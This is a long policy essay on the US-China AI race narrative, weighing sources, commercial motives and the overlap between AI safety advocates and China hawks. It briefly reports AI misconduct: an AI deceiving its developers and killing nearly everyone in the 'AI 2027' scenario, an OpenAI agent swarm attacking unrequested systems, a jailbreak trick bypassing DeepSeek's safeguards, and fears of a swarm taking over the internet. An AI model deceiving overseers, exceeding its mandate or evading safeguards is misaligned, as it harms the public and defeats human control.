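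Helberg went further on the day the report came out, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for the evidence the same day. He reported in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that AGI appears only a handful of times in the 793 pages, always where the commission recommends racing to build it. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment. Lovely also found that the commissioners refer to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and call OpenAI "a closed model", though it is a company. They define AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the best human minds at every task, which would make it hard to tell when the project had succeeded.

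Lovely's main point holds up, although he is wrong that the report has 344 endnotes. The chapter on emerging technologies alone has more than 600. The technical errors suggest that nobody who knew AI well checked the text closely, but they aren't evidence about Beijing's plans. Lovely argues that if Helberg had solid evidence that China is rushing to build AGI, it should have been in the report. He says he isn't claiming that China is not doing so.

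The commission could have found some support elsewhere. Hannas, the former CIA analyst on CSET's founding team, told the House Judiciary Committee that China is "aggressively pursuing alternate paths to advanced AI aimed at AGI". He meant routes other than the large language models American labs have concentrated on. Hannas has spent decades reading Chinese technical sources, so his view doesn't depend on Aschenbrenner's essay or on what people say in San Francisco. But it is still one team's reading, and research aimed at AGI somewhere in China doesn't amount to a national race to get there first.

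In April 2026 the commission heard almost the opposite from another researcher who has worked at CSET. Lohn (2026) testified that China "appears to be competing in a different AI race". According to this testimony, American companies are trying to build AGI that can improve itself, while Chinese companies are trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough for many purposes. The commission deserves credit for hearing this, but it did so 17 months after asking Congress for a Manhattan Project.

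### Two texts that warned about racing

Critics often list "Superintelligence Strategy" and "AI 2027" alongside Aschenbrenner's essay. Both expect fierce competition with China, but neither calls for a race to superintelligence.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published "Superintelligence Strategy" in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. They argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expect its rivals to hack the project before it succeeds or, if that fails, bomb its data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and conclude that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would invite attack. They want the United States instead to deter rivals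 from such a project, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and compete by making its own chips.

The argument assumes that Beijing would fear an American monopoly, a much weaker claim than that Beijing wants one for itself. Its main support is the analogy with nuclear weapons. Six weeks before the paper appeared, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer. The advertisement is compatible with the paper, since one can want to win without a crash programme, but few of its readers would have predicted the paper's position.

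"AI 2027" is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, an American company automates its AI research and pulls ahead. China's leader has preferred manufacturing to software, but in mid-2026 he gives in to his hawks, merges the country's leading AI efforts and directs most new chips to one huge site. Chinese spies steal an American model in early 2027. Later that year, the American company finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it. In one ending, officials press on because China is only months behind, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and regain control.

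*AI 2027* is a forecast, and fear of China causes the disaster in its first ending. Its authors in effect agreed in 2025 with those who said Beijing was not yet racing. They based the scenario on trends, about 25 war games and comments from more than 100 people. They also published supporting research on computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, the goals of AI systems and security, but no equivalent study of what China's leaders want. Their account of China "waking up" is the same idea as Aschenbrenner's, and he and Kokotajlo, one of the paper's authors, had worked at OpenAI at the same time, so the two accounts can't count as separate findings.

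### What the sources add up to

| Text | Claim | Source for the claim | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (urges a race) | China will make an all-out effort once its leaders take AGI seriously | The author's planning assumption | None |
| The same | China can compete by building and stealing | Public figures on chips and power; known thefts | Good, but about capability only |
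| "Machines of Loving Grace" (urges a lead) | Democracies must have the upper hand over authoritarian states | The author's reasoning; a forthcoming RAND paper for the strategy | Weak, because of the ties between RAND and the author's circle |
| USCC (urges a race) | The United States must race to AGI | No evidence of a Chinese AGI effort; a commissioner's assumption | None |
| Helberg, to Martina and Tong | China is already racing to AGI | Nothing in the commission's report | None |
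| "Superintelligence Strategy" (warns against a bid for monopoly) | Rivals would sabotage such a bid | Analogy with nuclear deterrence | Separate reasoning, but not about present aims |
| "AI 2027" (predicts a race and warns of it) | China commits to the race in mid-2026 | The authors' judgement and war games | Doubtful; overlaps with *Situational Awareness* |
| Hannas | China is pursuing other routes to AGI | His team's research on Chinese technology | Fairly good; a single team |

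The five texts contribute no independent evidence that Beijing is already trying to reach AGI, and Hannas contributes one piece from outside them. A reader who saw the claim in all five, and in the news stories about them, could easily have thought there were a dozen independent pieces of evidence. The evidence that China could become a serious competitor is much better, and events since have mostly supported that claim.

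This resembles a cascade in one respect, since people passed on a conclusion with little evidence behind it. But Aschenbrenner and Kuiken both said openly that they were assuming it, and Helberg was the first to state it as fact, when he spoke to a reporter.

### Readership is not influence

Aschenbrenner's essay was popular. Within weeks Axios published a ten-point digest, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), which included his warning that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Ivanka Trump shared the essay online. A commenter in a forum discussion, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, guessed that her post might have mattered more than the commission's recommendation, given how her father makes decisions. Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund based on his thesis, as Lawfare noted, so people had reasons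 other than policy to talk about him.

Biden's officials imposed the chip controls in October 2022, 20 months before the earliest of the five texts, so the texts could not have prompted them. Amodei recommended a policy the government already had, and Aschenbrenner praised the controls as "incredibly prescient". In this case policy influenced the essays at least as much as the reverse. The texts may have given officials who already wanted to hold China back a new sense of urgency and a new reason to do so, the arrival of AGI.

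AI policy writer Dean Ball recalls in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* that the commission's proposal made every AI policy researcher's phone light up at once. He regards the commission as well respected in Washington, but Transformer cites him as a reason to think the Manhattan Project was closer to a throwaway line than a serious proposal. The proposal did shape later argument. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) accept that American leadership in AGI is vital and object only that the Apollo programme would be a better model. Martell had been the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, so a former official did take up the idea, but that adds no evidence about China. The Trump administration's Action Plan of July 2025 contains no Manhattan Project for AGI. An executive order that November compared the Genesis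 Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research, to the Manhattan Project, but the comparison is too obvious to give the commission much credit for it.

The best evidence that a senior official read any of the five essays is for "AI 2027". Vice President Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it and was worried. He also warned in the same interview about pausing and ending up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. In the scenario, fear of falling behind China leads to catastrophe, yet Vance gave that fear as a reason not to stop. If the essay influenced him, the effect was not necessarily the one intended.

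To show that a text changed policy, an investigator would need a record of an official's position before and after reading it, or a draft or memo that uses its argument. Shares, sales and speaking invitations don't establish that.

Critics make the opposite mistake by treating a thin footnote as proof that a claim is false. Lovely compares the commission's report to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American hawks insisted that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, though it turned out to have four. But the original Manhattan Project also began with poor evidence about a rival. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb, based on little more than a halt in uranium sales and the presence of a senior official's son at a Berlin institute. Einstein was right about Germany's aim, and the country did have a uranium programme,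 but it never came close to a weapon and the fear that it was ahead was wrong. The weak evidence in 2024 likewise leaves open whether China had the aim attributed to it and whether it was ahead.

### What the authors have revised

After "AI 2027" appeared, its authors moved their expected dates later, then sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reports that all the update's authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. In the update, the authors put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

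Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. This makes the scenario's timing look much more plausible than it did a year ago and strengthens the argument that a short lead could matter, but it doesn't confirm the scenario's claims about China. The scenario has Beijing centralising its computing power by mid-2026, but Transformer reported that year that Beijing had made no concerted move to do so.

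Amodei became more explicit in January 2026, when he named the Chinese Communist Party as his chief worry among governments in *The Adolescence of Technology*. His reason was that China combines strong AI, autocratic rule and a surveillance state. This argument still rests on what Beijing could do with powerful AI, and by late 2026 he was also calling for limits on the pace of American development. Aschenbrenner's 12 to 24 months ran out in June 2026, but his forecast is hard to score because a successful theft of an American lab's secrets might well never become public.

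The prediction that China will "wake up" is easier to test, and the new timelines make testing it urgent. If Beijing responds to automated AI research as Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo expect, outsiders should see it merge rival labs, direct scarce chips to one project and restrict what its researchers publish. Writing that list down before the next surprising Chinese model appears would help people judge the claim fairly.

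## Checking whether commercial interest explains the narrative better

Janis's theory is about people who believe what they say. Many of the executives and investors who warn about a race with China also stand to gain from military contracts, lighter regulation or rising share prices. If they warn about China mainly for financial gain, then better meetings and more outside experts would not change what they say.

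Critics have long suspected that the story of an AI race with China serves technology firms and defence contractors, as He and Heeks found when they reviewed the literature in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*. The most detailed version of this argument is "When the Chips Are Down" (April 2026), an unpublished paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu's article in Transformer, which is largely based on that paper, covers the period from China's 2017 AI plan to the spring of 2026 and compares what company leaders said about China with the policies they wanted at the time. Its main finding is that the industry used one story to argue for export controls, military partnerships and less regulation. The story also persisted when Trump replaced Biden, even though the policies attached to it were reversed.

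The article's authors have views and funding ties of their own. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an earlier passage in which he says that many of its promoters "stand to benefit from it directly". Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder, Open Philanthropy, also funds the journalism centre where Liu works. That money could bias the article in either direction. The article criticises think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded, but most of its targets are companies fighting the kind of safety rules that many people around the foundation want.

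### What companies have asked for

Some proponents of the race narrative wanted government money, as Sam Altman reportedly did when he told officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". An official later called this a sales pitch, but that was the official's inference about Altman's motive.

Scale AI gained more from its warnings. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and the company won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. In January 2025, he ran a newspaper advertisement that linked to a five-point plan for winning the race. The advertisement could not have helped win the 2022 deal, but as a Pentagon supplier, Scale AI had good reason to want the department to spend more on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding had already risen from roughly $800 million in 2021 to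 $1.8 billion in 2024.

More often, companies wanted to avoid regulation. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, which would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

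The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about the race with China. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". That August, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

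OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan is the clearest case of a company using one argument to support many requests. According to Transformer, the submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the submission's warning of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI would profit from cheaper training data whatever Beijing was doing, which is a good reason to suspect that it wanted looser copyright limits before it had an argument about China. But a company that sincerely feared China might also think it needed everything OpenAI requested.

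These arguments reached legislators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses linked American values to unregulated AI development and that several senators then made the same link. This shows that the companies helped spread the argument. It is weaker evidence that they persuaded anyone, because the senators may well have already been worried about China.

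Like the groupthink study of the Challenger disaster, this history has no comparison group. It is based on a search for companies that mentioned China while asking for something. A fairer count would also include times when companies lobbied for the same things without mentioning China, and any times they cited China while arguing against their own interests.

### The order that Trump postponed

Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity a few hours before it was due on 21 May 2026. The order would have set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government new models up to 90 days before release. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks had all spoken with him since the previous evening. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding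 that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

Several details complicate the apparent explanation that companies used China to defeat a rule they disliked. One of Axios's sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", so the callers may have been telling him what he already thought. Nobody has reported whether they mentioned China. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that some sources blamed chief executives' scheduling conflicts. Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed the administration to shelve the order, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Meta and xAI did not immediately reply to Axios.

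The industry was also divided. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that OpenAI supported the order, which counts against any theory that treats "the AI companies" as having one interest. The postponement was also short. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that by 2 June Trump had issued an order giving the government up to 30 days with new models. The opponents may have won a shorter review, but the race argument did not stop the policy.

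### How sellers come to believe their pitch

The choice between cynics and sincere believers leaves out a third possibility. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder asked why great powers so often expand until they provoke ruinous opposition. His answer starts with groups that gain a lot from an aggressive policy, such as armed services and arms makers. Taxpayers bear the cost, but each loses too little to organise against the policy. The groups that gain also tend to have the best information about the foreign threat, so they can easily exaggerate it.

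A single group is usually too weak to get its way, so groups trade support. In Germany before 1914, heavy industry and the navy wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. Landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which angered Russia. Each got what it wanted most, and the country acquired more enemies than any of them would have chosen. To justify the whole programme, the coalition needed what Snyder called strategic myths, such as the belief that rivals would back down if Germany was tough enough.

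Snyder's last step was "blowback", in which leaders who repeat a myth for years may come to believe it, and their successors may never have heard anything else. Even leaders who don't believe it may have promised the public too much to retreat.

Rendall and colleagues cite Snyder when they compare the AI industry's lobbying with earlier cases of exaggerated threats. They think some of the people promoting the threat probably believe their own story, while others may be inflating it on purpose. Snyder's theory fits the Action Plan fairly well, since the plan promised something to defence contractors, model developers, exporters and supporters of chip controls, and presented all of it as a way to win the race. The theory fits the dispute over chip sales badly, because it describes coalition partners who give each other what they want, and Nvidia and the supporters of controls have spent years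 trying to defeat each other. Snyder also expected open debate in democracies to expose many strategic myths, and the dispute over chip sales has been very public.

David Sacks shows how hard it can be to separate belief from commercial interest. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) describes him as seeing a potentially existential race with China and believing that any federal regulation would hurt American technology companies. He has also invested in Meta and xAI. There is no particular reason to doubt his sincerity, but his investments would have given him a reason to call Trump even if he did not hold these beliefs.

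### What each explanation predicts

An episode can help to decide between interest and belief only if the two would have led to different behaviour. Wang's advertisement does not help, because a worried defence contractor and a cynical one would both have been glad to run it. Three kinds of evidence are more useful.

| Evidence | If money drives the warnings | If belief drives them | Main difficulty |
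|---|---|---|---|
| Private views | People worry less about China in private than in public | They worry as much in private | Few records are public, and confidential briefings are also attempts to persuade |
| Changes in revenue | A company's position changes when its customers or costs change | It changes when new facts about China appear | The same event often changes both |
| Positions held at a cost | The company drops a position that loses it money | It keeps the position | A loss now may protect profits later |

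Someone who has come to believe his own sales pitch would sound as worried in private as in public, so private records can expose a cynic but can't show that money played no part in forming a belief.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund reportedly now manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres. People usually believe the predictions they put money behind, so the fund is evidence that he believes in rapid AI progress. It reveals very little about his view of Beijing, because these investments pay off if the United States builds a great deal of computing power, whatever China's leaders intend. They also give him a financial interest in the build-out he recommends.

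### Nvidia

Nvidia's position closely matches its commercial interest. It wants to sell chips to China, and it has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". According to Phenomenal World, Jensen Huang argued to Trump for H20 sales on the grounds that it was better to keep China dependent on American chips.

That argument could still be right, and Kyle Chan, who doesn't sell chips, partly agrees with it. A company's commercial interest explains why it repeats an argument so often, but the argument needs to be checked separately.

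China's reluctance to buy the H20 and H200 may provide a better test of Nvidia's motives. If Huang decided that those sales were gone for good and Nvidia then stopped making its argument about Chinese dependence, revenue would seem to have been the motive. If Nvidia kept spending money and risking political goodwill to make the argument, it would be more plausible that the company believed it, though it could also be hoping to win the market back.

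Nvidia's position also counts against the idea that commercial interest created the race narrative. Nvidia has the most to gain from selling chips to everyone, and it has been arguing against the most alarming version of the narrative, in which self-improving AI gives the first country to develop it a lasting lead.

### Anthropic

Commercial interest would also explain why Anthropic supports chip controls. The company develops models and does not sell chips, so the controls cost it little and slow down Chinese competitors that offer cheaper models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it were allowed to build powerful AI first. He may be entirely sincere, but a chief executive who cared only about profit would have supported the same policy.

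His position on speed is more informative. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown in September, and that Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving. This counts against the crudest commercial explanation, that companies talk about China only to escape regulation, because such companies would be unlikely to ask for limits on their own industry or annoy a president who can do them a lot of harm.

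A company's support for a coordinated slowdown doesn't rule out commercial interest, because the slowdown would bind competitors too, and leading companies could keep their places while spending less on the next model. This may be what Trump's allies meant by "self-serving". Their accusation also shows how easy the charge is to make, since critics say the labs profit from racing and the White House says they profit from slowing down. People can nearly always find some way that a large company gains from its position, so an investigator should write down what would count against the charge before looking at the company's record.

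AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that Altman called regulation "essential" before Congress in 2023, and that within 15 months he was lobbying against what the institute considers a minor safety provision. In 2026 OpenAI supported the order that the leaders of Meta and xAI reportedly opposed. Altman and OpenAI may have changed positions because political power shifted, because it gave them a competitive advantage, or because they changed their minds about the danger. Altman's public statements are consistent with all three explanations.

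### Looking for private views

The best evidence on private views so far concerns officials. In January 2025 two Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's most senior people "came back to China", whatever they had said in public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the reporters as calling the officials "unusually blunt in private". This supports sincere belief, since officials who were only using China as an excuse would have had less reason to dwell on it in private. But they were still talking to reporters and may have wanted their concern about China reported.

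Nothing comparable is public for the companies. Transformer gives their published arguments but no reply from any of them to the charge of self-interest. Their statements to investors might help, because executives can face lawsuits for misleading shareholders. In February 2025 Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China" (Povolny, 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*). He may well believe it, but the claim would also have pleased shareholders in a defence contractor.

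As things stand, commercial interest explains fairly well why companies spend so much to spread the argument and why they attach it to so many requests. It explains much less about why Biden's officials believed the argument, and there is no good evidence that most of the executives disbelieve it.

Security spending would be a more revealing test. A lab that really expected Chinese theft of its secrets to decide the future of the world would pay for protection even if doing so delayed products and no customer asked for it. Auditors could compare each lab's security budget with its warnings about China, and check whether the spending came before or after officials began to demand it.

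## Why AI safety advocates and China hawks backed the same policies

Many people with no stake in an AI company also want the United States to stay ahead of China, and many of them are either China hawks or AI safety advocates. China hawks, who favour confrontational policy towards the Chinese government, worry about what it would do with powerful AI. AI safety advocates worry that, whichever country builds powerful AI, humans could lose control of it or terrorists could use it to make weapons. People in both groups came to support chip controls and an American lead.

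If AI safety advocates and China hawks came to back the same policies independently, each camp's view would seem to confirm the other's. How much weight their agreement deserves depends on what they agree about and how independent they were.

### The safety case for controls and a lead

Building a frontier model takes skilled people, data, algorithms and a great many chips. Researchers can change jobs and anyone can copy a published method, but chips are physical objects that governments can count, and only a handful of companies make the best ones. A government that controls those companies' sales has some control over who can build the most capable AI. Supporters call this approach "compute governance", where "compute" means computing power.

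In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Chinese technology policy consultant Paul Triolo traces the idea to people working on AI alignment. One was Jack Clark, who helped write a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and later co-founded Anthropic. Triolo says they first worried that anyone might misuse AI, and that the focus then shifted to China. That shift needs a separate justification, because someone whose only reason for limiting computing power was the risk of AI escaping control would limit American data centres too.

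The usual justification is that close rivals pressure each other to cut corners. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that labs in a close race would release models without enough testing, and that governments afraid of falling behind would hesitate to regulate them. It also argues that Chinese labs are less careful. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025. A US government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

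Those figures are a good reason to worry about Chinese models, but they are weaker evidence that holding China back would make American labs more careful, because American labs also race one another. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In 2026, while the United States was ahead, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

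The last step is to use a large lead over the rival country to slow down and work on safety before it catches up. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models, unlike today's, were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers would have learned little from studying them.

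The size of the lead therefore matters. In its paper, Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, but in November Amodei put the American lead at rarely more than six to 12. If the lead is nine months and the government insists on keeping six in reserve, only three are left for safety work, even if the work requires more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks learning how to align superintelligence will take many years, longer than any plausible lead. Chip controls also don't require a company or a president to use the lead for safety.

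### The military and human-rights case

China hawks value America's lead in AI itself. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). In September, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away, as *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports.

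Anthropic, a company founded on concern about safety, makes the hawks' argument at greater length than Bessent does. Its paper reports that China's army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and argues that a new AI capability could reach the field in weeks. Anthropic also argues that if a Chinese lab had been the first to build a model like Mythos Preview, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, and it helped the developers of the Firefox web browser fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025.

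The human-rights argument is that dictatorships have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI may remove that need. Chinese security agencies have already combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people in Xinjiang, a region in China's far west.

Triolo replies that the companies building China's best models are civilian, with little or no connection to the army. But an army can still use a civilian company's model. China's record of repression is strong evidence of how Beijing would use AI, but weaker evidence that an American lead in frontier AI would prevent that use. China built its surveillance system in Xinjiang with technology far less advanced than today's. An American lead would not dismantle that system, though it might keep it from becoming cheaper and spreading to other countries.

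### Whether the two camps confirm each other

| Premise | The safety case | The hawks' case |
|---|---|---|
| Chips largely determine who is ahead | Depends on it | Depends on it, as an argument for controls |
| Very powerful AI may arrive soon | Depends on it | Stronger if true, but drones and surveillance are worrying anyway |
| Humans may lose control of AI | Central for most advocates | Doesn't depend on it; some hawks play it down |
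| Beijing would use a lead to dominate or repress | Doesn't depend on it, though Anthropic believes it | Depends on it |
| American labs would use a lead to be more careful | Depends on it | Doesn't depend on it |
| Beijing is trying to reach AGI first | Requires only that Chinese labs are close behind | Requires only that China could get ahead |
| An agreement with Beijing is worth seeking | Many advocates think so | Many hawks doubt it |

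The two camps support chip controls for different reasons, and neither case depends on the claim that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first. Having two arguments behind them may make the controls a better policy, but the camps' agreement can't confirm that claim and adds almost no support to the race narrative. Both arguments also depend on the importance of chips, so both would fail if Chinese labs could keep up without them.

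The two camps also overlapped. Tarun Chhabra, who helped design the 2022 controls, presented Anthropic's position to the Senate in December 2025, testifying that advanced chips and chipmaking tools were "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Counting the Biden administration and Anthropic as two sources of support for controls therefore counts him twice. Triolo adds that Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation was CSET's main funder, was also an early funder of Anthropic.

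### The main objections

Triolo thinks the controls have hurt AI safety. He points to Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China and Beijing's retaliatory limits on exports of critical minerals and rare earths. He also argues that global safety rules cannot work without Chinese companies and officials, and that American policy has blocked such rules. In his view, the policy's designers never brought together people who understood China's politics, its economy and the chip business.

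Anthropic answers the first point by noting that Beijing launched its large chip programmes years before the controls. It also cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The reply shows that China already wanted to make its own chips, but it doesn't rule out that the controls made Beijing try harder.

Events since 2025 have given mixed support to Triolo's argument that controls hinder cooperation. Trump and Xi agreed on their guardrails three days after the Commerce Department's rule on rented computing power, so controls don't prevent every agreement. But many safety advocates most want an agreement to slow AI development, and Triolo may still be right that controls make that harder to reach.

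There is also real resentment in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely read post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI. Liu also said he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race", because other companies would develop their models even if he held back. He is only one researcher, but he was writing on a personal blog, so his post is better evidence of private feeling than a ministry's statement.

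The socialist magazine Jacobin makes the more political charge that the safety movement helped feed a new cold war. Some people close to the movement have similar worries. A post on the forum of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement to which many safety advocates belong, objects to Amodei's argument about China under the title *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*. The safety movement gave the hawks technical expertise and an argument that appealed to people who disliked hawks, but it can't have started the conflict, because the first Trump administration had already restricted sales to Huawei in 2019.

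Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in "The Manhattan Trap" (2025) that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it self-defeating. The prospect of a decisive strategic advantage makes the race seem worthwhile, but it also creates the dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe: a first strike by the rival and loss of control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman add that the few people controlling the AI could use it to overpower their own democracy. They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does.

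Whether a government should hold back depends on how likely the other side is to do the same, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the government values mutual restraint at 10 and a race between both countries at 3. Holding back while the other side races is worth 0. Racing alone is worth 7, because the government would win but might lose control of the AI. If the other side holds back with probability *q*, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 7*q* + 3(1 − *q*). Restraint is better whenever *q* is above one half, so inspections that raise trust could stop the race.

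If the government thinks loss of control is unlikely and values racing alone at 12, racing is worth 12*q* + 3(1 − *q*). This is more than 10*q* for every value of *q*, so no amount of trust would make holding back the better choice. A hawk and a safety advocate could therefore agree about what China was likely to do and still disagree about whether to race.

The hawks' best reply is that *q* is low, because nobody can yet check whether a country has stopped training powerful models. That is a reason both to develop ways of checking and to keep racing until they exist. One can also support chip controls without supporting faster American development, since the controls slow China. Beijing may not see the difference. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning by FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan if they thought American companies were close to AGI. An overwhelming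 American lead could make them think they were running out of time to act.

### The alliance in 2026

Anthropic's May paper shows the alliance at its closest. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the gaps in its controls and stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, Washington has left the gaps open, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese AI is spreading through poorer countries. The paper recommends tighter controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI. It supports talks with Chinese safety experts but says they will go best if the United States is far ahead.

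Neither scenario includes an agreement between the two governments to slow down, or an American lab with a commanding lead losing control of its AI. These omissions are strange for a company that takes both possibilities seriously, and they make a large lead look safer than the company's own warnings suggest.

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower progress in AI. He argued that AI was helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's swarm had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the whole internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek coordination with China.

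Both Beijing and the hawks criticized the essay, which also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America wanted "technological hegemony". One Chinese commentator complained that Amodei wanted Beijing's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected from the hawks' side and praised Trump's instinct that whoever wins AI wins. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, thought China's position might change if its own companies saw more signs of catastrophic risk in their models.

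Amodei kept the premise of a race. He wrote that he agreed with Bessent about the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead and, in Bauschard's summary, argued that democracies could slow down only by the amount of their lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeats that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and supports maintaining export controls. According to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), he told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". But he no longer concludes that America should therefore go as fast as it can, and he rejects the claim that no agreement with Beijing is feasible.

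Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming it would obey Beijing. This is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese projects would be dangerous whether or not they kept control of their AI. Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks is weaker, since he describes failures across the industry, including at Anthropic, in the same essay.

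In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If every American lab had stopped for six weeks, the United States would have lost 12% to 23% of a lead of six to 12 months. Because only Anthropic stopped, it lost some ground to OpenAI, but the United States lost very little to China. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues.

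By then some safety advocates had turned against the company. On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported, in "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO", that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers included Max Tegmark, who in 2024 had attacked the strategy of racing for a lead. Because they also included people who want AI to develop faster, the statement is poor evidence of what safety advocates as a group think about China. But its criticism is relevant to the last step of the safety case, which works only if the leading company slows down.

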